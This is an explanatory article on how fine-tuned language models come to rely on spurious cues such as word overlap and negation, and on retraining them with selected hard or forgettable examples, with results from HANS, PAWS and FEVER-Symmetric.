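# Retraining a language model on selected training examples to reduce reliance on spurious cues

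## Spurious cues, counterexamples and the tests that detect them

Fine-tuning adapts a general-purpose language model to one task. The model has already learned much about language through pretraining on a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then train it further on examples with recorded answers, or labels, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs mostly match those labels. They test the model on part of the dataset held back from training. The share of these examples it gets right is called the in-distribution accuracy, because they come from the same source as the training examples.

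High in-distribution accuracy can hide a model's reliance on spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in most of the training data but are not what makes the label correct. Word overlap is one such cue in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In the standard training data, a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis usually does imply it, so a model that had learned only to answer "implied" whenever the words match would do well on most matching pairs. It would fail on an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), in which the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors" but does not imply it.

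A counterexample is a training example on which the cue points to the wrong label. The pair about the doctors and the lawyer would be one if it were in the training set. A cue-agreeing example is one on which the cue points to the right label, such as "The banker near the judge saw the actor" followed by "The banker saw the actor". If low overlap predicts "not implied", then an implied hypothesis in entirely new words is also a counterexample.

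Papers use different names for counterexamples and cue-agreeing examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) calls counterexamples "minority examples", and some other papers call them "bias-conflicting" examples. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) calls cue-agreeing examples "biased examples". The phrase "spurious example" is ambiguous because it can mean either kind.

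Models learn the word-overlap rule partly because far more training examples support it than contradict it. In MNLI, the usual training set for natural language inference, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A model can get those right by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second crude rule about negation.

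### Three training sets and their shortcut tests

An ordinary held-out set has the same mix of examples as the training set, so a model that relies on a spurious cue does well on both. Researchers detect this reliance with a shortcut test, which is a test set from a different distribution, built so that following a given cue produces wrong answers. Most of the evidence on retraining comes from three pairings of training set and shortcut test.

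MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs and three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. HANS tests whether models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS pairs from sentence templates, building each hypothesis from words in its premise, and the hypothesis follows in exactly half of the pairs. A third of the pairs test overlap in general. The others test narrower versions of the cue, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced") or a complete clause of it ("The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist"). HANS has only two labels, so a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" answers both count as non-entailment. The 2019 study tested four models, including BERT, a pretrained model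 that Google released in 2018. All four almost always got the entailment pairs right but scored below 10% on most kinds of non-entailment pair. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

QQP (Quora Question Pairs) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in each pair are paraphrases. The cue is again word overlap, which here suggests that they are. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with exactly the same words on both sides, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Their dataset, also called PAWS, adds pairs that have the same words but different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". For the part based on QQP, a program swapped words within real questions and kept the results that a language model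 rated as natural. Human annotators then corrected the sentences, and five of them judged whether each pair was a paraphrase.

BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. When Zhang and colleagues added nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, the PAWS score rose to 85.0% and the QQP score did not change. The model could therefore learn to distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS if it saw enough examples. *Parameter-Efficient Quantum NLP for Paraphrase Detection* (2026) uses 1,000 PAWS pairs as a robustness test.

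In the fact-verification dataset FEVER, a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. The spurious cue is the wording of the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving one label. They traced this to annotators having made false claims by altering existing ones, often with a negation. In the training set, the phrase "did not" appeared with the label "refutes" 83% of the time. The cue looks stronger when the "too little information" cases are left out. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that, on the remaining cases, RoBERTa scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% from the claim and evidence together. RoBERTa has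 the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

To build the shortcut test FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took a claim and its evidence (Tim Roth is an English actor) and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence for a contrary fact (he is American). Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is labeled "supports" once and "refutes" once, so the claim alone does not predict the label. BERT's accuracy dropped from 86.2% on FEVER's own "supports" and "refutes" pairs to 58.3% on the new pairs.

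Scores on these tests mean little without knowing what a program with no understanding would get.

| Trained on | Shortcut test | Pairs | Coin flip | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | 30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| QQP | PAWS, QQP test part | 677 | 50% | about 72% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, full set | 956 | 50% | 50% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 717 | 50% | about 53% |
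| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 712 | 50% | probably 50% |

The last two rows are partly inferred. The full set has 239 groups of four pairs, and 717 is three times 239, so version 1 seems to leave out the original FEVER pairs, which leaves slightly more "supports" labels than "refutes" labels. Schuster and colleagues later released version 2 with a separate development set of 708 pairs, and the sizes in that version fit complete groups of four.

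PAWS needs more care. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe it as well balanced with respect to word overlap, but the labels in its QQP part are not balanced at all: only 31.3% of the 12,665 pairs are paraphrases. Among the 677 test pairs the share is probably lower. Utama and colleagues report that BERT got 96.9% of the paraphrases right and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give the overall accuracy of that same model as 34.3%. Those three figures fit together if about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would then score about 72%, and one that followed the cue every time would score about 28%. BERT's 34% was close to pure cue-following. It also means that a model can climb a long way on PAWS just by becoming more reluctant to answer "paraphrase". (QQP itself leans the same way, if less: *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark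 that includes it, puts non-paraphrases at 63%.)

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across groups defined by each combination of label and cue, so it reveals failures that such averages can hide. Every PAWS pair has high overlap, so the only two groups are paraphrases and non-paraphrases. BERT's worst-group accuracy, on non-paraphrases, was 9.8%. Utama and colleagues also tested product-of-experts, an earlier remedy that reduces the influence of training examples that a cue-only model already gets right. It raised worst-group accuracy to 49.9% but lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. On the estimated label balance, overall accuracy would have risen from 34% to about 56%, which is still worse than never answering "paraphrase".

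The smaller tests are also noisy. With around 700 pairs, sampling error alone gives a score a 95% margin of plus or minus three to four points, so a two-point gain on PAWS or FEVER-Symmetric is weak evidence of improvement. HANS has 30,000 pairs, but they come from just 30 templates, and scores on it can vary by several points between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### What happened when the counterexamples were gone

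By 2020, pretrained models were doing noticeably better on HANS than models without pretraining. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested whether this was because pretraining had prepared the models for sentence patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, and they arrived at a different explanation.

BERT and RoBERTa were each fine-tuned in two sizes. On HANS, the smaller BERT averaged 62.5% and the larger RoBERTa 77.1%, against 49.9% for a BERT that started from random weights. Non-entailment examples were then removed from MNLI, starting with those in which the largest share of hypothesis words also occurred in the premise. HANS accuracy fell as more examples were removed. After 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most of the pretrained models were near chance, about as poor as models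 with no pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not lower accuracy.

The pretrained models therefore owed their advantage to counterexamples already in MNLI, from which they generalised better than other models did. Few of these counterexamples were clear ones. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, while McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, found 261. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, so the removals also took out many pairs with only partial overlap, and these had probably been helping too.

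In a second experiment, on QQP, Tu and colleagues removed far fewer examples. They used a BERT model whose PAWS accuracy had risen to 45.9% through training on QQP and natural language inference data at the same time. When they removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete overlap, less than 0.1% of QQP, PAWS accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead left it at 44.3%. In-distribution accuracy was 91.3% in all three cases, so the drop could not be detected from that measure alone.

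Without the extra data, better pretraining had hardly improved PAWS scores, and the best model reached 42.6%. Tu and colleagues suspected that some patterns take more counterexamples to learn. They fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each shortcut test. Accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% with the whole set. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and grammatically more complex. The number of counterexamples needed may therefore differ widely between cues, even cues with the same name.

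Longer training also improved accuracy on counterexamples. Three or four passes through the training set, or epochs, are typically enough for in-distribution accuracy, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off at about the third. Its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss, the error measure that training minimizes, took more than 15 epochs to get near zero on MNLI's high-overlap non-entailment pairs, much longer than the average for all examples. With longer fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues got 62.5% accuracy from BERT on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, but the gain on PAWS was smaller, from 33.5% to 36.1%. Developers who stop training when in-distribution accuracy stops improving are likely to stop before the model has learned the counterexamples.

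*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found the same tendency, but also a reason for caution. On the general-overlap part of HANS, the smaller BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 3.6% after one epoch to 43.5% after six, while its accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 97.3% to 62.0%. The two halves are equal in size, so overall accuracy rose only from roughly 50% to 53%. The model relied much less on the cue but had learned little else that separated the two classes. Larger models did better; the larger RoBERTa, for example, improved from 81.4% to 92.4% on the non-entailment pairs and lost almost nothing on the others. The paper concludes that any method aimed at word overlap should have to beat a large model with long fine-tuning, which is a fair requirement and a harder baseline than an ordinary three-epoch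 BERT.

If a model's performance on shortcut tests depends mostly on the counterexamples in its training data, and it learns them slowly because they are rare, developers can train it on them more. In the first stage, they fine-tune the model on the full training set. They then select a subset in which counterexamples are more common. They can do this without knowing the cue, by choosing examples that a selection model (often a weaker one) gets wrong during its own training. In the second stage, they fine-tune the first-stage model further on that subset alone. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did this for three epochs at a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller.

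## How examples are selected for the second stage

Someone who knows the cue can search for counterexamples directly, as Tu and colleagues did when they sorted MNLI by word overlap. When the cue is unknown, researchers usually look for hard examples, which a model learns late, unreliably or not at all. Hard examples are not the same as counterexamples, but the two overlap because of the order in which a model learns.

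### Why counterexamples stay hard

Early in training, a model changes fastest in whatever direction reduces the loss on most of the data. Relying on a cue that is easy to detect and usually right does this. The loss then falls on examples where the cue is right and rises on counterexamples, because the model gives their correct labels lower and lower probability.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this in a simplified setting with two labels. Let s be the strength of the cue, c the strength of the true feature, and α the share of training examples that agree with the cue. (A feature is strong, roughly, if training on one example moves the model's output a lot on other examples that share the feature.) The model learns the cue faster than the true feature at the start of training if

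s × (2α − 1) > c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of cue-agreeing examples minus the share of counterexamples. If the two kinds are equally common, the factor is zero, and the model's reliance on the cue does not grow, even if the cue is very strong.

Suppose that s is 3, c is 1 and 90% of examples agree with the cue. The left side is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the condition holds. The true feature pushes the output on every example towards the correct label at a rate of c/2, or 0.5. The cue pushes at half of 2.4, or 1.2, towards the correct label on cue-agreeing examples and away from it on counterexamples. The net rate is therefore 1.7 on cue-agreeing examples and −0.7 on counterexamples. Both kinds start with a loss of about 0.69, the loss of an even guess. After 0.1 units of time, the loss is roughly 0.61 on cue-agreeing examples and 0.73 on counterexamples. If only 60% of examples agreed with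 the cue, its push would be 0.3, and the model would improve on counterexamples from the start. With these values of s and c, the loss on counterexamples rises at first only if more than two thirds of examples agree with the cue.

In a second version of the analysis, the strengths of the spurious cue and the true feature vary from example to example. If a counterexample has a faint cue or an unusually clear true feature, its loss can fall from the start of training, so a search for hard examples will miss it. MNLI pairs such as "I don't care" and "I care", which a crude rule about negation classifies correctly, may be counterexamples of this kind.

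The mathematics describes only the very start of training, in an infinitely wide network that has random initial weights and separate parts for the cue and the true feature. A pretrained language model does not fit that description. Fazla and Hashemi also treat the strengths as unknown quantities, so the inequality explains a tendency but cannot be used to predict whether a particular dataset will show it. Their main experiments used four image datasets and no text. In one of these, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is whether the background is land or water. A network's output for the background alone settled much faster than its output for the bird alone. The more direct evidence for text is that Tu and colleagues' models were slow to learn MNLI's high-overlap non-entailment pairs.

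### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues select examples by forgetting, a measure that they took from work on images by Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. The procedure is short:

1. Train the selection model on the full training set for five epochs.
2. After each epoch, record whether the model classifies each training example correctly.
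3. Count a forgetting event whenever an example goes from right after one epoch to wrong after the next.
4. Select every example with at least one forgetting event, and every example that the model never got right.

The four pairs below and their probabilities are invented. The label is either "implied" or "not implied", and the model is right when it gives the correct label a probability above 0.5.

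| Premise → hypothesis | Correct label | Probability of correct label, epochs 1–5 | Forgetting events | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef thanked the waiter in the kitchen → The chef thanked the waiter | Implied | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0 | No |
| The chef thanked the waiter → The waiter thanked the chef | Not implied | 0.10, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 | 0 (never right) | Yes |
| The bakery had sold every loaf → No bread was left | Implied | 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 1 | Yes |
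| The nurse who met the pilot slept → The pilot slept | Not implied | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 | 0 | No |

The kitchen pair agrees with the overlap cue and the other three contradict it. The algorithm selects the pair with the chef and waiter swapped because the model never gets it right, and the bakery pair because the model gets it right after the second epoch and wrong after the third. It misses the nurse pair, which the model learned late but did not forget. If training had stopped after three epochs, the nurse pair would have counted as never learned and been selected. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that forgetting needs no cut-off. This is true of step 4, but the number of epochs partly acts as one.

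Toneva and colleagues ranked examples by their number of forgetting events, with never-learned examples at the top. The counts were fairly stable across training runs with different random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, they also applied shuffled updates to a network. Examples then had at most two forgetting events, and usually fewer than one. In the text datasets, most forgettable examples had exactly one event or were never learned. One event is weak evidence that an example is hard, so some examples probably ended up in the subset by chance.

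### Why researchers use a weak selection model

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used BERT itself as one selection model, but preferred two much smaller ones. The first, a bag-of-words model, pools the vectors for a sentence's words into one vector, which discards word order. It gives "The chef thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the chef" the same vector, so it cannot distinguish this pair from two copies of the same sentence. It can classify the pair correctly only by memorising something about those particular words. The second, a BiLSTM, is an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. It keeps word order but encodes the two sentences in a pair separately, which makes detailed comparison difficult.

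The weak models had several times as many forgettable examples as BERT.

| Training set | Bag of words | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63,390 (16%) | 46,740 (12%) | 17,748 (5%) |
| QQP | 71,116 (19%) | 76,634 (20%) | 20,498 (5%) |
| FEVER | 76,368 (31%) | 68,406 (28%) | 21,066 (9%) |

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues justify the preference partly by arguing that small models memorise less, so counterexamples stay hard for them. Their own figures make this doubtful. Any example a model still gets wrong after the last epoch is forgettable by definition, so the bag-of-words model must have finished with at least 84% accuracy on MNLI's training data, compared with 64% on held-out data. BERT's figures were at least 95% and 84.5%, a minimum gap of 10.5 points rather than 20. It is more likely that many counterexamples drop out of BERT's forgettable set because BERT learns them properly.

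The weak models' subsets produced larger gains on HANS than BERT's own subset did. This remained true when the researchers cut the bag-of-words subset down to the size of BERT's, so the advantage did not come only from having more examples. A selection model can also be too weak to narrow the training set much. For a model with just seven input features, including word overlap, about 200,000 examples in MNLI were forgettable, or half the training set.

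### How far the subset contradicts the cues

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured two known cues in the full data and in each subset to check whether forgettable examples contain a higher proportion of counterexamples. The first cue was word overlap, the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. A value of 1 means the sentences use exactly the same set of words. In each cell below, the first figure is the average for positive examples (entailment, paraphrase or "supports") and the second is the average for all others.

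| | MNLI | QQP | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.15 |
| Forgettable, bag of words | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Forgettable, BiLSTM | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Forgettable, BERT | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.18 |

In the full data, average overlap is higher for positive examples than for negative ones in all three datasets. In the weak models' subsets for MNLI and QQP, it is higher for negative examples. In BERT's subsets for those datasets, the two averages are equal, and on FEVER the gap shrinks but positive examples still have higher overlap.

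The second cue was a negation word, such as "not", "no" or "never", in the second sentence, or in the claim for FEVER. For this cue, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of negative examples (contradiction, non-paraphrase or "refutes") with such a word, and the second is the percentage for the rest.

| | MNLI | QQP | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 31.5 / 10.4 | 6.2 / 4.0 | 16.4 / 1.2 |
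| Forgettable, bag of words | 9.9 / 11.5 | 4.1 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Forgettable, BiLSTM | 11.5 / 11.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Forgettable, BERT | 14.2 / 12.3 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 6.3 / 2.5 |

The gap narrows in every subset and reverses in five of the nine. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a hypothesis with a negation word is a contradiction roughly 60% of the time in the full data. If the labels were also equally common in the bag-of-words subset, about 30% of such hypotheses there would be contradictions, slightly below the one-third expected for a hypothesis chosen at random.

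The cues therefore lose most of their predictive value in the subset, and no one had to identify them before selecting the examples. This is a weaker result than a subset consisting mostly of counterexamples. One would expect equal averages from a balanced mixture of cue-agreeing examples and counterexamples, and many forgettable examples may be hard for reasons unrelated to either cue.

### Other measures of difficulty

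Forgetting is one of several signals that researchers compute from a model's predictions. The simplest is misclassification, which selects the examples that a model gets wrong at one chosen moment. Final loss ranks examples by how little probability the model gives the correct label at the end of training. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, whichever of them is correct. (Disagreement between two models is another option.)

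Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced two measures that use the whole course of training. If p₁ to p_E are the probabilities of the correct label after each of E epochs, then

confidence = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

Confidence is the mean of the probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". The invented pairs have the following confidence and variability values.

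| Pair | Final loss | Final entropy | Confidence | Variability | Forgettable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.07 | No |
| Chef and waiter swapped | 1.90 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Bakery | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Nurse and pilot | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.31 | No |

Selecting the examples misclassified after the last epoch would pick only the swapped pair. Ranking by final loss puts the swapped pair far ahead of the others. Ranking by variability puts the nurse pair, which forgetting missed, first. It puts the swapped pair last, behind even the kitchen pair, because the model was so consistently wrong about it. Ranking by entropy favours the bakery pair because entropy doesn't depend on the correct label, and a model that follows the cue very confidently has low entropy on the examples where the cue fails.

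Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared training the second stage on forgettable MNLI examples with training it on various percentages of the examples with the highest final loss. The forgettable examples gave better accuracy on both MNLI and HANS, the shortcut test. Selecting by final loss also requires a cut-off, and the obvious way to choose a good one is to try several on HANS. But this relies on knowing the cue, which the method is meant to do without.

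Swayamdipta and colleagues got a less favourable result for forgetting, though in a different kind of experiment. They trained the larger RoBERTa from its pretrained state on only a third of a dataset. One dataset was WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles that require common sense, and the out-of-distribution test was an older set of similar puzzles. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 87.6% accuracy on that test, compared with 87.2% for the hard-to-learn third, 86.0% for the full dataset, 85.6% for a random third and 84.8% for the most forgotten third. On MNLI, training on the ambiguous third gave 66.9% on a separate diagnostic test, compared with 65.0% for the full dataset, with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy.

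These tests came from other sources and were not designed to defeat a particular cue, so the results are weak evidence about which signal finds the most counterexamples. They do show that selecting only difficult examples is risky. Training on less than a quarter of WinoGrande, chosen for ambiguity, failed altogether. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training work again.

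### A comparison on ten datasets

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of these signals in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. A coreset is a small subset meant to replace the full training set, so they trained each model on its subset alone, with no first stage. They used ten datasets with known cues, eight of images and two of text. The text datasets were MultiNLI (MNLI), where negation words are the cue for contradiction, and CivilComments, where a model decides whether an online comment is toxic and the cue is any mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people.

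Three of the five scores, forgetting, entropy and EL2N, came from a model trained on the full dataset. EL2N is the distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction. For text, the scoring model was BERT, the same kind of model that was later trained on the subset, so the study did not test a weak selection model. The other two scores came from a pretrained model's internal representation of each example. One is the distance to the nearest cluster of examples, and the other is the distance to the centre of the example's own class.

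The researchers tried five selection rules for each score: take the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring, those nearest the median, a spread across the whole range, or a random sample. They kept the classes as balanced as the data allowed. For comparison, they also built random subsets with the groups as balanced as possible, which requires knowing the cue.

They first measured how well each score ranks counterexamples above other examples, using average precision. This is 100% for a perfect ranking, and for a random one it equals the share of counterexamples in the data. Among the image datasets, the forgetting score reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ranking, but only 35.9% against 30.4% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds. EL2N and entropy did substantially better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison,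 even though entropy gives low scores to confident errors.

On CivilComments, one of those five, forgetting carried comparatively little information about the cue. Distance to the class centre scored 37.3%, slightly below the random ranking's 38.2%, but it scored 45.8% when the researchers fine-tuned the representations first. On MultiNLI, the two families of score were about equally informative.

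Selecting the hardest examples, those with the highest EL2N scores, produced less biased subsets. With 40% of the data, the hardest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than a random sample on six of the eight image datasets, the same on one and worse on one. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest examples and 58.2% with a random sample.

The text results were much worse. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

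| Dataset | Share of data used | Random sample | Highest EL2N scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 5% | 32.5% (69.4%) | 3.2% (17.5%) |
| MultiNLI | 10% | 58.4% (73.6%) | 7.7% (19.5%) |
| MultiNLI | 40% | 60.5% (78.8%) | 46.0% (61.5%) |
| MultiNLI | 60% | 58.0% (80.1%) | 65.3% (73.9%) |
| CivilComments | 5% | 66.6% (77.3%) | 7.2% (11.1%) |
| CivilComments | 10% | 77.9% (85.3%) | 5.0% (10.0%) |
| CivilComments | 40% | 77.4% (88.8%) | 63.0% (84.3%) |
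| CivilComments | 60% | 72.4% (90.1%) | 55.4% (92.1%) |

The model's average accuracy on CivilComments was 10%. There are only two labels, so reversing every answer would have given 90%, which means the model had learned a real pattern backwards rather than failing to learn. This is probably because the hardest "toxic" comments look harmless to the selection model and the hardest "neutral" ones look toxic, so a model trained only on them learns to associate harmless-looking text with toxicity.

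Removing the bias directly by balancing the groups did not help on text either. With 40% of the data, the group-balanced subsets gave worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on MultiNLI and 72.0% on CivilComments, both lower than a random sample. No single selection rule was best on both datasets. At that size, the highest worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 65.6%, from spreading the selection across the range of EL2N scores. The highest on CivilComments was 79.3%, from taking the examples closest to a cluster centre, which are the least difficult by that measure.

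Dharmasiri and colleagues held the bias fixed to find out why a less biased subset can still produce a fragile model. On two image datasets, they kept the number of examples from each group constant and chose either the hardest in the group, the easiest or a random sample. Choosing the hardest gave worst-group accuracy equal to or lower than the other methods. The number of counterexamples in a subset is therefore not enough to judge it by, since a model seems to learn little from the most extreme ones that it can apply to other examples. In several cases where selecting the hardest examples had led to collapse, dropping the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy.

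It is uncertain how much of this applies to retraining. After the first stage, a model can already do the task, so it is much less likely to learn it backwards from a few epochs of training on hard examples at a low learning rate. But the finding about extreme examples concerns the quality of the subset, and there is no obvious reason a first stage would make poor examples useful.

### Mislabelled examples

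Some of those extreme examples have incorrect recorded labels, a problem called label noise. They look hard for much the same reason that counterexamples do, which is that the recorded label differs from the one the model has learned to predict from similar examples. The loss is high whether the mistake is the model's, as with a counterexample, or the annotator's, as with a mislabelled example.

Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The most forgotten examples were those with changed labels, and every changed example was forgotten at least once. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples in their text datasets were often labelling errors. In one WinoGrande puzzle, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them was careless, but Amy is wrongly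 labelled as the careless one. WinoGrande had fewer hard-to-learn examples than SNLI, an older inference dataset, possibly because its builders checked their labels more rigorously.

Even a low rate of label errors matters, because selection concentrates the errors in a smaller set. Suppose that 2% of MNLI's labels were wrong, or about 7,900 examples, and that all of these examples were forgettable for every selection model. They would make up 12% of the bag-of-words subset and 44% of BERT's. The 2% is hypothetical, but the calculation gives another reason to prefer a weak selection model, since the same errors make up a smaller share of its larger subset.

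Selecting by variability instead would leave out many mislabelled examples, because their variability is low when the model consistently disagrees with the label. But it would also leave out the pair with the chef and waiter swapped, which is correctly labelled and clearly contradicts the cue. Discarding the few percent of examples with the highest loss has the same drawback. No score based only on the model's predictions can fully separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones that contradict the cue, because they differ in whether the label is true.

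In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) select examples that contradict surface patterns in the data, rather than using difficulty scores, and call model errors an "opaque proxy" for the groups in a dataset. A large language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false of any text. A program runs these on the data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of it and again in a separate part. In MNLI, for instance, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. Training pairs that contain a pattern but have a label other than the one it predicts are counterexamples by construction, and a person can read which cue they contradict. The method can find only cues that fit in a line of code, and a contradiction containing "never" that an annotator wrongly marked as neutral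 would still count as a counterexample.

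## The second training stage: how many examples to use and how long to train

Once the selection model has finished its own training, the subset is ready, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues use it to retrain a larger model, usually BERT. The complete procedure is:

1. Train the selection model on the full training set for five epochs and collect its forgettable examples.
2. First stage: fine-tune the pretrained model on the full training set for three epochs.
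3. Lower the learning rate.
4. Second stage: fine-tune the same model on the forgettable examples alone for three more epochs.

On MNLI and QQP, the learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the first stage and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. On FEVER, it is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss function is the same in both stages. By the end, the model has trained on each forgettable example six times and on every other example three times.

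The second stage is a small adjustment. With four GPUs processing 32 examples each, the first stage on MNLI makes about 9,200 updates to the weights. The second stage makes about 1,500 if it uses the bag-of-words subset, at roughly a fifth of the learning rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure the second stage is about 3% of the first. The second stage is also faster, taking BERT about 15 minutes on MNLI compared with about 90 for the first. Training the bag-of-words model takes another 20 to 30 minutes.

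The selection fraction depends on the selection model. Across four selection models on MNLI, it ranges from 5% for BERT to 51% for the seven-feature model, which earlier researchers had designed with HANS in mind.

All four MNLI subsets raised accuracy on HANS, by between 6.0 and 7.6 points, although the largest is eleven times the size of the smallest. The largest also lowered MNLI accuracy the least, by 0.5 points compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for the others. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the subsets also differ in content, each having come from a different selection model. The amount of training differs too, since three epochs mean about 420 updates on BERT's subset and 4,700 on the seven-feature model's.

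### Separating the examples from the extra training

A second stage adds training, and Tu and colleagues had found that longer training alone improves accuracy on HANS. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a second stage on 63,390 randomly chosen MNLI examples, the same number as in the bag-of-words subset. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.6%, compared with 70.5% for the forgettable examples. The 0.7-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary BERT (±1.5). MNLI accuracy fell by 0.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the forgettable examples. The larger changes with the forgettable examples therefore come mostly from which examples are in the subset, rather than from the extra training.

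The control matches only the bag-of-words subset, so it does not show how much of the seven-feature model's gain came from training for three more epochs on 200,000 examples. It also does not match the subset's mix of labels. If entailment pairs are rarer among forgettable examples than in MNLI as a whole, the second stage would make BERT less likely to predict "entailment". That alone could raise its HANS score, since ordinary BERT predicts that label far too often. A random subset with the same label mix would test this.

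*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses stricter controls in an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a small patch added to the image as the spurious cue. The corrective training lasts for 10, 50 or 200 updates of 128 images each. The experiment compares counterexamples with random images, matched images without the patch, and no update. Before correction, adding the patch changed the model's prediction on 33.5% of test images. Counterexamples cut this to about 10%, still well above the 1.2% for a matching clean model. They also raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. A short round of retraining can therefore have a large effect when every example contradicts the cue and there is only one cue to correct.

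Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the first stage is necessary. They fine-tuned pretrained BERT on the forgettable examples alone, and it performed poorly.

| Training examples | Number | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable, BERT | 17,748 | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| Random | 17,748 | 74.7% | 50.8% |
| Forgettable, BiLSTM | 46,740 | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Random | 46,740 | 78.8% | 51.3% |
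| Forgettable, bag of words | 63,390 | 68.2% | 55.4% |
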